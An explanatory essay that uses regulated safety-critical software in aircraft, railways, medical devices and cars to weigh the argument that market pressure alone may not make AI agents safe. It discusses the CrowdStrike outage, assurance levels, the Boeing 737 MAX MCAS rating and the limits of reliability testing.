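# Regulated safety-critical software as a counterexample to market-driven unreliability

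## The argument from unreliable commercial software and the exception to it

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It moves an airliner's control surfaces, keeps two trains off the same stretch of track, sets the dose an infusion pump delivers and controls how hard a car brakes. Regulators, published standards or the prospect of lawsuits oblige the companies that make such products to produce evidence that they are safe. Engineers use the word "assurance" to mean both the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety and the work of producing them. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it.

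Sellers of most commercial software, such as payroll systems and office programs, decide for themselves when it is ready to release, and defects are common. Some people argue that because decades of expensive failures did not make ordinary software reliable, such failures may not make general-purpose AI agents safe either. These agents are AI systems that have no single fixed function and use software tools to carry out open-ended instructions. The usual counterexample is the regulated safety-critical software in aircraft, railways, medical devices and cars. How much it weakens the argument depends on exactly what its proponents claim.

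### The argument in steps

1. Commercial software has failed often, and expensively, for decades.
2. The companies that sell it and the companies that buy it have known about the losses and have had money to gain from preventing them.
3. Most commercial software is still unreliable.
4. Costly failures therefore do not, by themselves, push an industry into making reliable products.
5. AI agents are commercial software too, and companies sell them under much the same pressures.
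6. A run of costly but minor failures may therefore not make AI agents safe before a serious one happens.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about history. Step 4 is a causal inference from them, and step 5 is an analogy. A critic can attack the analogy without disputing any of the history. The word "minor" in step 6 limits the worry to failures that the seller easily survives, since a large enough disaster can change an industry.

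One such failure came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on corporate machines. The computers crashed, and staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million Windows devices, under one per cent of the total. The cyber-insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover at most $1.08 billion of it (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could monitor. Of the 1,098 hospital services that went down, 239 dealt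 directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans.

CrowdStrike may pay for very little of the damage from the outage. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that Delta Air Lines, which cancelled 7,000 flights, estimates its own cost at $550 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed parts of Delta's lawsuit to go ahead. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap damages on any surviving claims in the single-digit millions of dollars, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, which would be less than two per cent of the loss Delta claims.

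The Biden administration had already taken a similar view of software security in its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy. It argued that free markets and voluntary frameworks had imposed "inadequate costs" on companies with insecure products, the National Criminal Justice Association reported, and it proposed making vendors liable. The strategy also said that the market still rewards companies that release quickly over those that wait, according to the trade magazine Government Technology.

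A more ordinary explanation of step 3, though, is that buyers may prefer cheap software that sometimes crashes to expensive software that almost never does. If so, the market has delivered the reliability that people were willing to pay for, and step 4 applies only where the people who get hurt did not choose the product, as with the hospital patients affected by the Falcon outage in July 2024.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more optimistic about AI. Safety, he said in remarks that O'Reilly published, is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". *AI as Normal Technology*, his essay with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the case at greater length, largely from the example of self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the field on safety outcomes, whereas the more aggressive Cruise was heading for closure in 2025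 and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of the difference in commercial success. But by their own account, a large part of Cruise's trouble was the loss of its licence, which was a regulator's decision. They also accept that unregulated markets often fail on safety, because companies can leave others to bear the harm until regulation stops them. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* concludes that companies in the same industry will cut corners without enough regulation and clear standards. The self-driving case is therefore decent evidence for markets backed by a regulator, but weak evidence for markets alone.

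### Three claims that the exception might counter

People who cite aircraft software against the pessimists could be denying any of three claims. The impossibility claim is that no amount of spending can make complex software highly reliable. The no-learning claim is that failures never lead to lasting improvement. The market claim is that market pressure alone does not produce reliability. The numbered argument depends only on the market claim.

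Aircraft software is enough to refute the claim that highly reliable software is impossible. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reported that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error, though software had played a part in lesser accidents and incidents. Aircraft software performs specific functions, such as flight control or fuel management, and Rushby describes all passenger aircraft as fundamentally similar, with innovations arriving in generations 10 or 20 years apart. The example shows that high reliability is possible under those conditions, but not whether it is possible for a system with no fixed function.

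The claim that the software industry never learns is also wrong. Rushby credits much of aviation's record to its habit of investigating all accidents and incidents and using the lessons in later standards. "Never" is too strong for ordinary commercial software too. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company added the missing check to its program within six days, and it has since begun releasing such updates in stages. These repairs changed only one company's product, whereas a lesson added to an aviation standard reaches every manufacturer that uses it.

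The good record of regulated software is consistent with the market claim and may support it, since that record appears where somebody other than the customer insists on evidence. The support is only partial, because Rushby is unsure how much of the credit belongs to the software guidelines. He also points to the small number of suppliers, most of them with long experience and a culture of safety, and to the close watch that Boeing and Airbus have kept on them. Airlines and manufacturers have commercial reasons to avoid crashes as well. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people can usually trace harm in transport to a product, so the damage to a company's reputation is immediate. Aviation offers no clean comparison between similar software built with and without a regulator.

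If the market claim is true, the numbered argument still stands, but it is no longer a reason to think that AI agents cannot become safe. It instead raises the question of what could play the role for AI agents that regulators, standards and courts play for aircraft and trains.

### The four regimes and their legal force

Most of what people often call "the regulations" for such software is not law. A law typically states what the product must achieve. A technical standard, which engineers from industry and government write together, describes a way to achieve it, and an authority may announce that it will accept that way. Some standards have no such backing and bind a company only because its customers, or a court, expect it to follow them.

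Regulation of safety-critical software is clearest for aircraft. A manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in Europe has certified it. The US regulation is legally binding but brief. It requires more severe failures to be less likely and contains little about how to write software. DO-178C, a set of guidelines from the industry body RTCA, provides the detail. The FAA described the previous version as "a means, but not the only means" of securing approval, and it treats DO-178C the same way. An applicant may propose another route but has to show that it serves the same purpose. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not software by itself, because many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between systems.

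Railway signalling software decides whether a train may enter a section of track. Binding EU legislation on railway safety and interoperability requires official authorisation before signalling equipment goes into use. The European standards body CENELEC wrote the software standard, EN 50128, and replaced it in 2023 with EN 50716. Such standards are voluntary in themselves, but the 2023 version of the EU's binding technical specification for signalling lists EN 50128 by name, which gives the older standard more legal force than DO-178C has.

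The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the regulations of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) govern medical devices in the United States. The FDA reviews most moderate- and high-risk devices before sale and exempts many simple ones. IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, is voluntary. The FDA recognises it, so a manufacturer can declare conformity and submit less documentation, or it can support its submission another way. Rushby doubts that a single standard suits medical devices as well as it suits aircraft, because the devices differ so much from one another.

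Cars are the most loosely regulated case. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, is voluntary. In the US, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, none of which requires ISO 26262. Manufacturers face pressure after sale from recalls and from lawsuits in which departing from the standard can count against them. European countries require approval of each vehicle type, and some United Nations regulations require a safety analysis of electronic controls such as steering, but these rules do not make ISO 26262 compulsory either. Carmakers commonly write the standard into their contracts with suppliers, so those suppliers have little choice but to follow it.

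### Reliability, safety and security

The numbered argument starts from unreliable software and ends with unsafe agents, but reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a system works as required for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people. Security, a third property, is the ability to withstand deliberate attack.

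A railway signal that turns red whenever its electronics detect a fault may delay trains every week, which makes it unreliable but quite safe. Software that is reliable in the narrow sense of meeting its requirements (the written statements of what it must do) can be more dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, as its requirements called for. Aviation's record looks worse if those crashes count as software failures. Levy and Perl (2026) still write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial crash stems from a failure in software certified under DO-178.

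A system can be certified, or work reliably, without being secure. Levy and Perl want to certify neural networks on the aviation model, in which a regulator sets an acceptable failure rate and a statistical test checks it. Their certificate covers only errors that arise inside the network, not malicious attacks, so a system could pass honestly and still be easy to subvert. Insecure systems can also do their job for years. *What can we learn from insecure domains?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines this puzzle. It describes cryptocurrency, ordinary networked computers and AI agents as full of security holes, but observes that people routinely use them without losing everything. One commenter answers that users keep to known paths where losses stay small.

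That is a fair objection to anyone who infers imminent disaster from bad security. It is less useful to someone worried about harm to people, because the main loss in the essay's everyday examples is money. It also leaves open what happens when an agent departs from the known paths on its own.

### Why software fails through design errors

Mechanical parts such as brake pads and bearings wear out, and even bearings from the same batch crack at different times. Engineers can therefore measure how long a part lasts, replace it early or fit a spare. These methods do not work on software, because a program does not wear out. The computer running it can break, but that is a hardware failure. Software fails when a new combination of inputs reaches a fault that was already in the code or in the requirements behind it.

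The CrowdStrike crash is a clear example. In February 2024 the company released a version of Falcon in which one component was written to take 21 inputs, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. This caused no failures for five months because every test and every early update had a wildcard in the twenty-first position, which accepted any value, so the program never read the missing input. The update of 19 July put a specific condition there. The program then read memory past the end of its input list and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had passed the update because it was also written for 21 inputs. Microsoft's certification tests covered each new version of Falcon, but not updates like this one, which reached customers between versions as configuration data.

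An identical spare copy of a program gives no protection against a fault in the program, because the same input crashes both copies. For the same reason, a staged release would have helped CrowdStrike, because the company would have seen the first few machines crash before it sent the file to the rest.

Rushby found that essentially all flight-software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors, meaning that the software correctly implemented a faulty specification.

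It may seem odd, then, to speak of a failure probability at all. Rushby explains it by asking how likely it is that the software is "perfect", meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. By the ordinary rules of probability:

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software does not fail, so the probability of failure is the chance that a dangerous design error exists multiplied by the chance that use will trigger it if it does. Nuclear regulators assume that the error exists, setting P(imperfect) to 1, and rely on extensive random testing to show that a shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If they accepted that careful development had cut the chance of imperfection to one in ten, tests would need to show only fewer than one failure in 100 demands for the same overall result. Aircraft certification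 instead assumes that imperfect software will fail, so it depends entirely on evidence that the design error is absent.

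## How the possible harm sets the required rigour

Thorough software checking is expensive, so none of the four industries checks all its software equally rigorously. Engineers first work out how a product could hurt people and how badly, which is called hazard analysis. The worse the possible harm, the higher the assurance level, which sets how much evidence the developer must produce. If the engineers underestimate the harm, the developer can meet every requirement of the assigned level and still not check the software thoroughly enough.

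### From a list of functions to an assurance level

Engineers analysing an aircraft start by listing its functions and how each could fail. A function might stop working, work wrongly or act when it should not, and Rushby notes that stopping is often the least serious of these. The engineers then judge what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it, and give it one of five severity ratings. The rating determines how often the failure is allowed to happen and the assurance level required of any software that could cause it.

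| Severity | Effect of the failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margins or significant extra work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margins, which the crew can easily handle | 10⁻³ | D |
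| No effect | None on safety | No limit | E |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion hours. The rules also require that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Engineers use the ratings to change the design, then repeat the analysis on the new design. Rushby's example is a fire in the cargo hold. An automatic system that detects and puts out fires makes the hazard less severe, but it is also a new function, so engineers have to ask what happens if it fails during a fire and whether it creates new hazards.

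The safety analysis starts with the whole aircraft and moves to smaller and smaller systems, until it reaches parts whose insides engineers don't analyse further. They write requirements that each of these parts must meet exactly. Software is one of these parts, so its developers mostly check whether the code meets its requirements. The safety of those requirements depends on the analysis of the larger systems.

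### Where one in a billion comes from

US and European guidance describes a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if nobody expects it to happen in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby reports a simple calculation that turns those words into a number:

100 aircraft × 3,000 hours a year × 33 years ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

10 systems × 10 failure conditions in each = 100 possible causes of a catastrophe

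1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each cause

At exactly that rate, each of the hundred causes has about a one per cent chance of occurring in the life of the fleet, and together they would produce about one catastrophe.

A second calculation, from the European guidance, starts with the accident record. The generation of aircraft before software became widespread had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. System failures therefore caused about 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per flight hour. Dividing that rate by the same hundred causes gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each cause, as before.

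The agreement between the two calculations is weaker support for the 10⁻⁹ limit than it seems, because both assume a hundred causes. An aircraft with a thousand causes would need a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ for each to be equally safe. The first calculation also assumes a fleet far too small for a modern airliner. If 3,000 aircraft each flew the same hours, the 10⁻⁹ limit would allow about 30 catastrophes over their lifetime, which nobody would accept. Rushby points out that recent types have been built in the thousands and still have a better safety record than the older aircraft. The limit is now mostly a convention, and the European guidance describes it as "an aid to engineering judgement".

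### Railways, cars and medical devices

Railway engineers decide how often a dangerous failure of a signalling function would be tolerable, given the harm it could do. That rate determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour, for each function |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

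The software that keeps two trains out of the same section of track is normally SIL 4, so its target failure rate is close to the one for catastrophic failures in aircraft.

ISO 26262, the car standard, combines three judgements. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how easily the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm. A table converts the three scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to D, or into "quality management", meaning ordinary good practice is enough.

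An electric power-steering motor that turned the wheels by itself at motorway speed could cause a fatal crash, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time at such speeds, which makes exposure E4. If fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could hold the car in its lane, controllability is C3 and the function is rated ASIL D. If the manufacturer instead judges that at least 90 per cent could do so, controllability is C2 and the rating falls to ASIL C. At 99 per cent, they are C1 and ASIL B. A different judgement about drivers can therefore lower the required rigour by two levels, even though the motor and the possible crash are the same.

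Medical devices have two classifications that are easy to confuse. The FDA puts the whole device in Class I, II or III, from low to high risk, which largely determines how it reviews the device before sale. IEC 62304 classifies the software inside the device. Under the 2006 edition as amended in 2015, software is Class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, Class B if it could lead only to less serious injury, and Class A if it could not create an unacceptable risk. When assigning a class, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail.

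They may take account of protection outside the software. If a separate mechanical valve limits the flow from an infusion pump to a harmless rate, the pump's software may belong in a lower class. The FDA is stricter in its 2023 guidance on software documentation. It asks for fuller documents whenever a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and manufacturers have to judge that risk before considering any protective measures.

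### Numerical targets, but duties about correctness

The aircraft scale limits how often failures may happen, but the developer of Level A software does not have to demonstrate a failure rate. Testing could not demonstrate such a low rate, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The developer instead has to show that the software meets its requirements, and the higher levels mostly demand more evidence of the same kind. Railway and car standards make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 suggests a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for dangerous random hardware failures at ASIL D, but for software it lists methods of development and testing.

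Rushby calls this a conundrum because it is unclear how more checks for errors turn software fit for a 10⁻⁷ function into software fit for a 10⁻⁹ one. He considers the question important and says it has received "scant attention".

### How Boeing rated MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX's software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that these engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was already high. It therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

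*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes how MCAS worked. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to make it move the stabiliser. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

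Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as "minor". It rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it expected the pilots to notice the movement and correct it. The JATR, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined that expectation in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only a little over one degree in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

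The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know in advance which failure is coming. The JATR team found no studies to support the figure. The three-second reaction time dated from an era when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and one FAA document on it was from 1968. A NASA study had found much longer reaction times among working airline pilots, even for abnormal events they expected.

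Boeing tested its rating with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor failure that might cause it. In a real failure, the false reading would also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several warnings at once would affect the pilots' response. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, so the regulator shared in the error.

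According to the Indonesian findings that AirInsight quotes, the "major" rating also spared Boeing two more-rigorous analyses, one that works upwards from the failure of each part and one that works downwards from an accident to its possible causes. The rating also made the single sensor acceptable, because the rules forbid reliance on a single part only where its failure could be catastrophic. The JATR team found that MCAS did not compare sensors and had no limit on its authority that would have kept the effects of a failure within the rating.

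Boeing rated an MCAS failure in less usual flight conditions as "hazardous", a category with a tolerated rate of 10⁻⁷. It met that target partly by counting a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the system itself had to meet a target of only about 10⁻⁴. The JATR team objected that the one-in-1,000 figure is meant to help choose flight tests and is not a standard way to show that a system is safe.

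### More authority, but the same rating

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. Flight tests then showed that the MAX's handling near a stall at low speeds was unacceptable, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. A single activation could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. Boeing repeated its pilot evaluation in the simulator and kept the rating at "major".

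The larger limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would have reached its original limit in under three seconds, before the pilot's four seconds were up. It took about nine seconds to reach the new limit, so a slow response now allowed far more movement. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct each one before the next began.

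The JATR team found no documented safety analysis of MCAS that included the low-speed values. The system safety assessment covered Revision C of the requirements, but Boeing added the values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing saw no need to update the assessment because it had judged high speed to be the critical case. A separate study of combined failures considered only the worst sensor failure, with one sensor lost and the other wrong. Because that failure was already catastrophic, Boeing did not revise the study when it introduced MCAS, so nobody studied the simpler case of one wrong sensor.

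The rules for modified aircraft made this easier to miss. They require a manufacturer to assess whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged from the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the assessment, even though an error in one could now cause MCAS to move the tail.

An independent reviewer might have caught the problem. The FAA delegates part of its work to employees of the manufacturer. It first kept the MCAS safety documents but later delegated those too. The Boeing unit that acted for the FAA had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The descriptions of MCAS that reached the FAA were scattered across several documents. The JATR team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

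The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General also found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the increase in MCAS's authority, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reported from the same investigation that FAA staff who joined flight tests knew about the change, but certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. The Inspector General's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS.

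### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly replaced angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigator, the KNKT, reconstructed the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The stick shaker started at takeoff and continued for about 96 minutes. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor more than two minutes after he had radioed air traffic control about failed instruments. When he reconnected the motor, the problem came back almost immediately, so he disconnected it again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

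That flight partly supports Boeing's view that a trained crew could stop an MCAS failure. But this crew had a third pilot to help and took minutes to find the answer. The captain's written report did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with a different crew and the same false reading. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds and the pilots brought it back up. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the final six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS because the description was removed from the draft during certification.

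On 7 November the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used them on 10 March 2019, after one sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the other's. By then the nose was too far down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Turning the stabiliser by hand takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabiliser is out of position. About half a minute before the crash, the electric motor appears to have been back on. The pilots made two short corrections, MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days later.

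A higher software level would have done little to prevent the two crashes, because more testing against the same requirements would have confirmed the same behaviour. A catastrophic rating could have prevented them by ruling out a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger that behaviour. The NTSB did not settle how well the pilots had performed, but noted that experts generally want aircraft designed to limit the consequences of human error.

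### Changes since the crashes

In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree. It allows one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it limits the movement so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator for an MCAS failure.

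Correcting the method of analysis has been harder than correcting the aircraft. One of the NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA was to make manufacturers of all large airliners, not just the MAX, consider every warning that might accompany a failure before they rely on a quick response from the pilots. Another was to develop proper tools for testing assumptions about how pilots respond, which a joint study by the FAA and industry had found lacking as early as 2002. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating the review of a safety assessment, except in routine matters, until the agency has checked the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour. The JATR team had also urged the FAA to speed up a revision of its main rule on system safety, which an expert group had recommended in the early 2000s. The FAA issued the new rule in August 2024.

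As part of the MAX's return to service, the FAA used simulators to test how quickly pilots respond to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

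## What the developer must show

No company can run flight software long enough to measure a failure rate of one per billion hours, so developers of the most critical aircraft software have to show in great detail that its requirements, code and tests are consistent with one another.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate the target

Suppose a program has a constant failure rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does run that long without failing, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made the result less than 5 per cent likely:

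e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

This upper bound falls to 10⁻⁹ per hour only when n reaches about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years of running one unit. A thousand units running side by side would still need 340 years, and a single failure in that time would spoil the demonstration.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Software that only just met this target would fail about once in 1.1 million years on one unit, or once in 114 years with 10,000 units running at once. Testers can rarely afford more than ten units because fault-tolerant computers are so expensive.

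Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same answer by working out how much confidence a test justifies. If an observer has no prior opinion of the software and it runs for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, it therefore has only a 50% chance of surviving a thousand more. For an observer to give it even odds of surviving a million hours after that test, they must have given it even odds of surviving roughly that long before the test began.

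Testers usually fix the bugs they find, but this doesn't shorten the test nearly enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure on each input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take more than 300,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would rule that out.

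Another idea is to have separate teams write their own versions of the same program and let the computer compare the versions' answers. If two versions each had a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour and failed independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be 10⁻¹⁰. But in experiments, separately written programs have often failed together, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. A second version helps, but much less than it would if failures were independent, and measuring how much it helps would take the same impossibly long test.

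Testing is far more useful for systems that act rarely and have a less strict reliability target. By the same formula, about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that a nuclear shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. A flight-control computer, by contrast, handles ten or more inputs every second. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct.

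DO-178C calls for evidence of careful development. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data, because these did not produce "results in which confidence can be placed".

Littlewood and Strigini object that a development method's record is weak evidence too. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. They accept that good practice makes software more likely to be free of dangerous faults, but not that it establishes a particular failure rate. In 2011 they called it "astonishing" that engineers still could not agree on what reliability a developer may claim for following the practices for a given safety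 integrity level (SIL).

### One requirement, from the aircraft to the code

Suppose an aircraft has software that controls its thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If a reverser opened in flight, the pilots might lose control, which is why the software is Level A. Under the guidelines, its engineers write several descriptions of what it must do, each more detailed than the last.

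| Step | What the engineers write |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The reversers shall open only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. |
| High-level software requirement | The software shall command the reversers to open when the left or right main wheels carry weight and the reverse lever is pulled, and at no other time. |
| Low-level software requirement | Read the inputs every 20 milliseconds. Treat a set of wheels as carrying weight after five "closed" readings in a row from its switch. Set Deploy to true if Left or Right is true and Lever is true; otherwise set it to false. |
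| Code | `Deploy := (Left or Right) and Lever;` |

The five readings, which stop a flickering switch from counting as a landing, are in the low-level requirement but are not in the system requirement. Engineers call this kind of addition a derived requirement. They have to consider its effect on the whole aircraft, because a tenth of a second's delay might matter there even if it looks harmless in the code.

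Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. In one test, they pull the lever with both wheel switches open and check that the reversers stay shut. In others, they supply abnormal data, such as a flickering switch signal or a lever reading outside its possible range.

The developer then has to document the links from each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it, and back again. This is called traceability. Following the links forwards reveals requirements that nobody has implemented or tested. Following them backwards reveals code that nobody asked for, perhaps a command that a programmer used to open the reversers in a workshop trial and forgot to remove. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that code without a requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly.

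For many of these checks, someone other than the person who wrote an item must verify it. An independent reviewer would compare the low-level requirement with the high-level one and might ask what happens if a wheel switch sticks.

The developer also keeps every requirement, code file, test and result under configuration control. Each item has a version number, and anyone who changes an approved item must record the change and repeat the checks it affects. Otherwise the evidence can describe a different product. For example, Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS covered an earlier revision of the requirements than the one the FAA certified.

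DO-178C extends these duties to configuration data. A developer must verify a data file together with the program that reads it, or test the program over the whole range of values the file could contain. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 was such a file. Testing every permitted value in the twenty-first position would have crashed the program in the laboratory.

### The number of objectives

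DO-178C expresses these duties as objectives. One objective is that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. The developer chooses how to meet each objective but, according to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, should meet every one that applies to the software's level.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
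| D | 26 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

The figures for independent checks come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Other counts are three lower at each level from A to D. By any of these counts, Level A differs from Level B much more in who does the checking than in what they check.

The 1992 edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives at Level A. The increase does not mean the rules became much stricter. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) recounts that the revision committee wanted to update them "without raising the bar", and some of the new objectives had been in the text of the old edition but missing from its tables.

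### Testing each condition separately

A program can pass all its tests if none of them run the faulty code, so developers also measure how much of the code the tests run. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

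The decision to open the reversers has three conditions, and four tests are enough.

| Test | Left wheels carry weight | Right wheels carry weight | Lever pulled | Reversers should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the left wheels and have different outcomes, so the left wheels alone can change the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the right wheels, and tests 1 and 4 for the lever.

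If the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the reversers would open only with weight on both sets of wheels. The faulty code would still pass two tests that together satisfy the Level B rule, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. It would fail test 1, because the reversers would stay shut when they should open.

MC/DC also requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of conditions. A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

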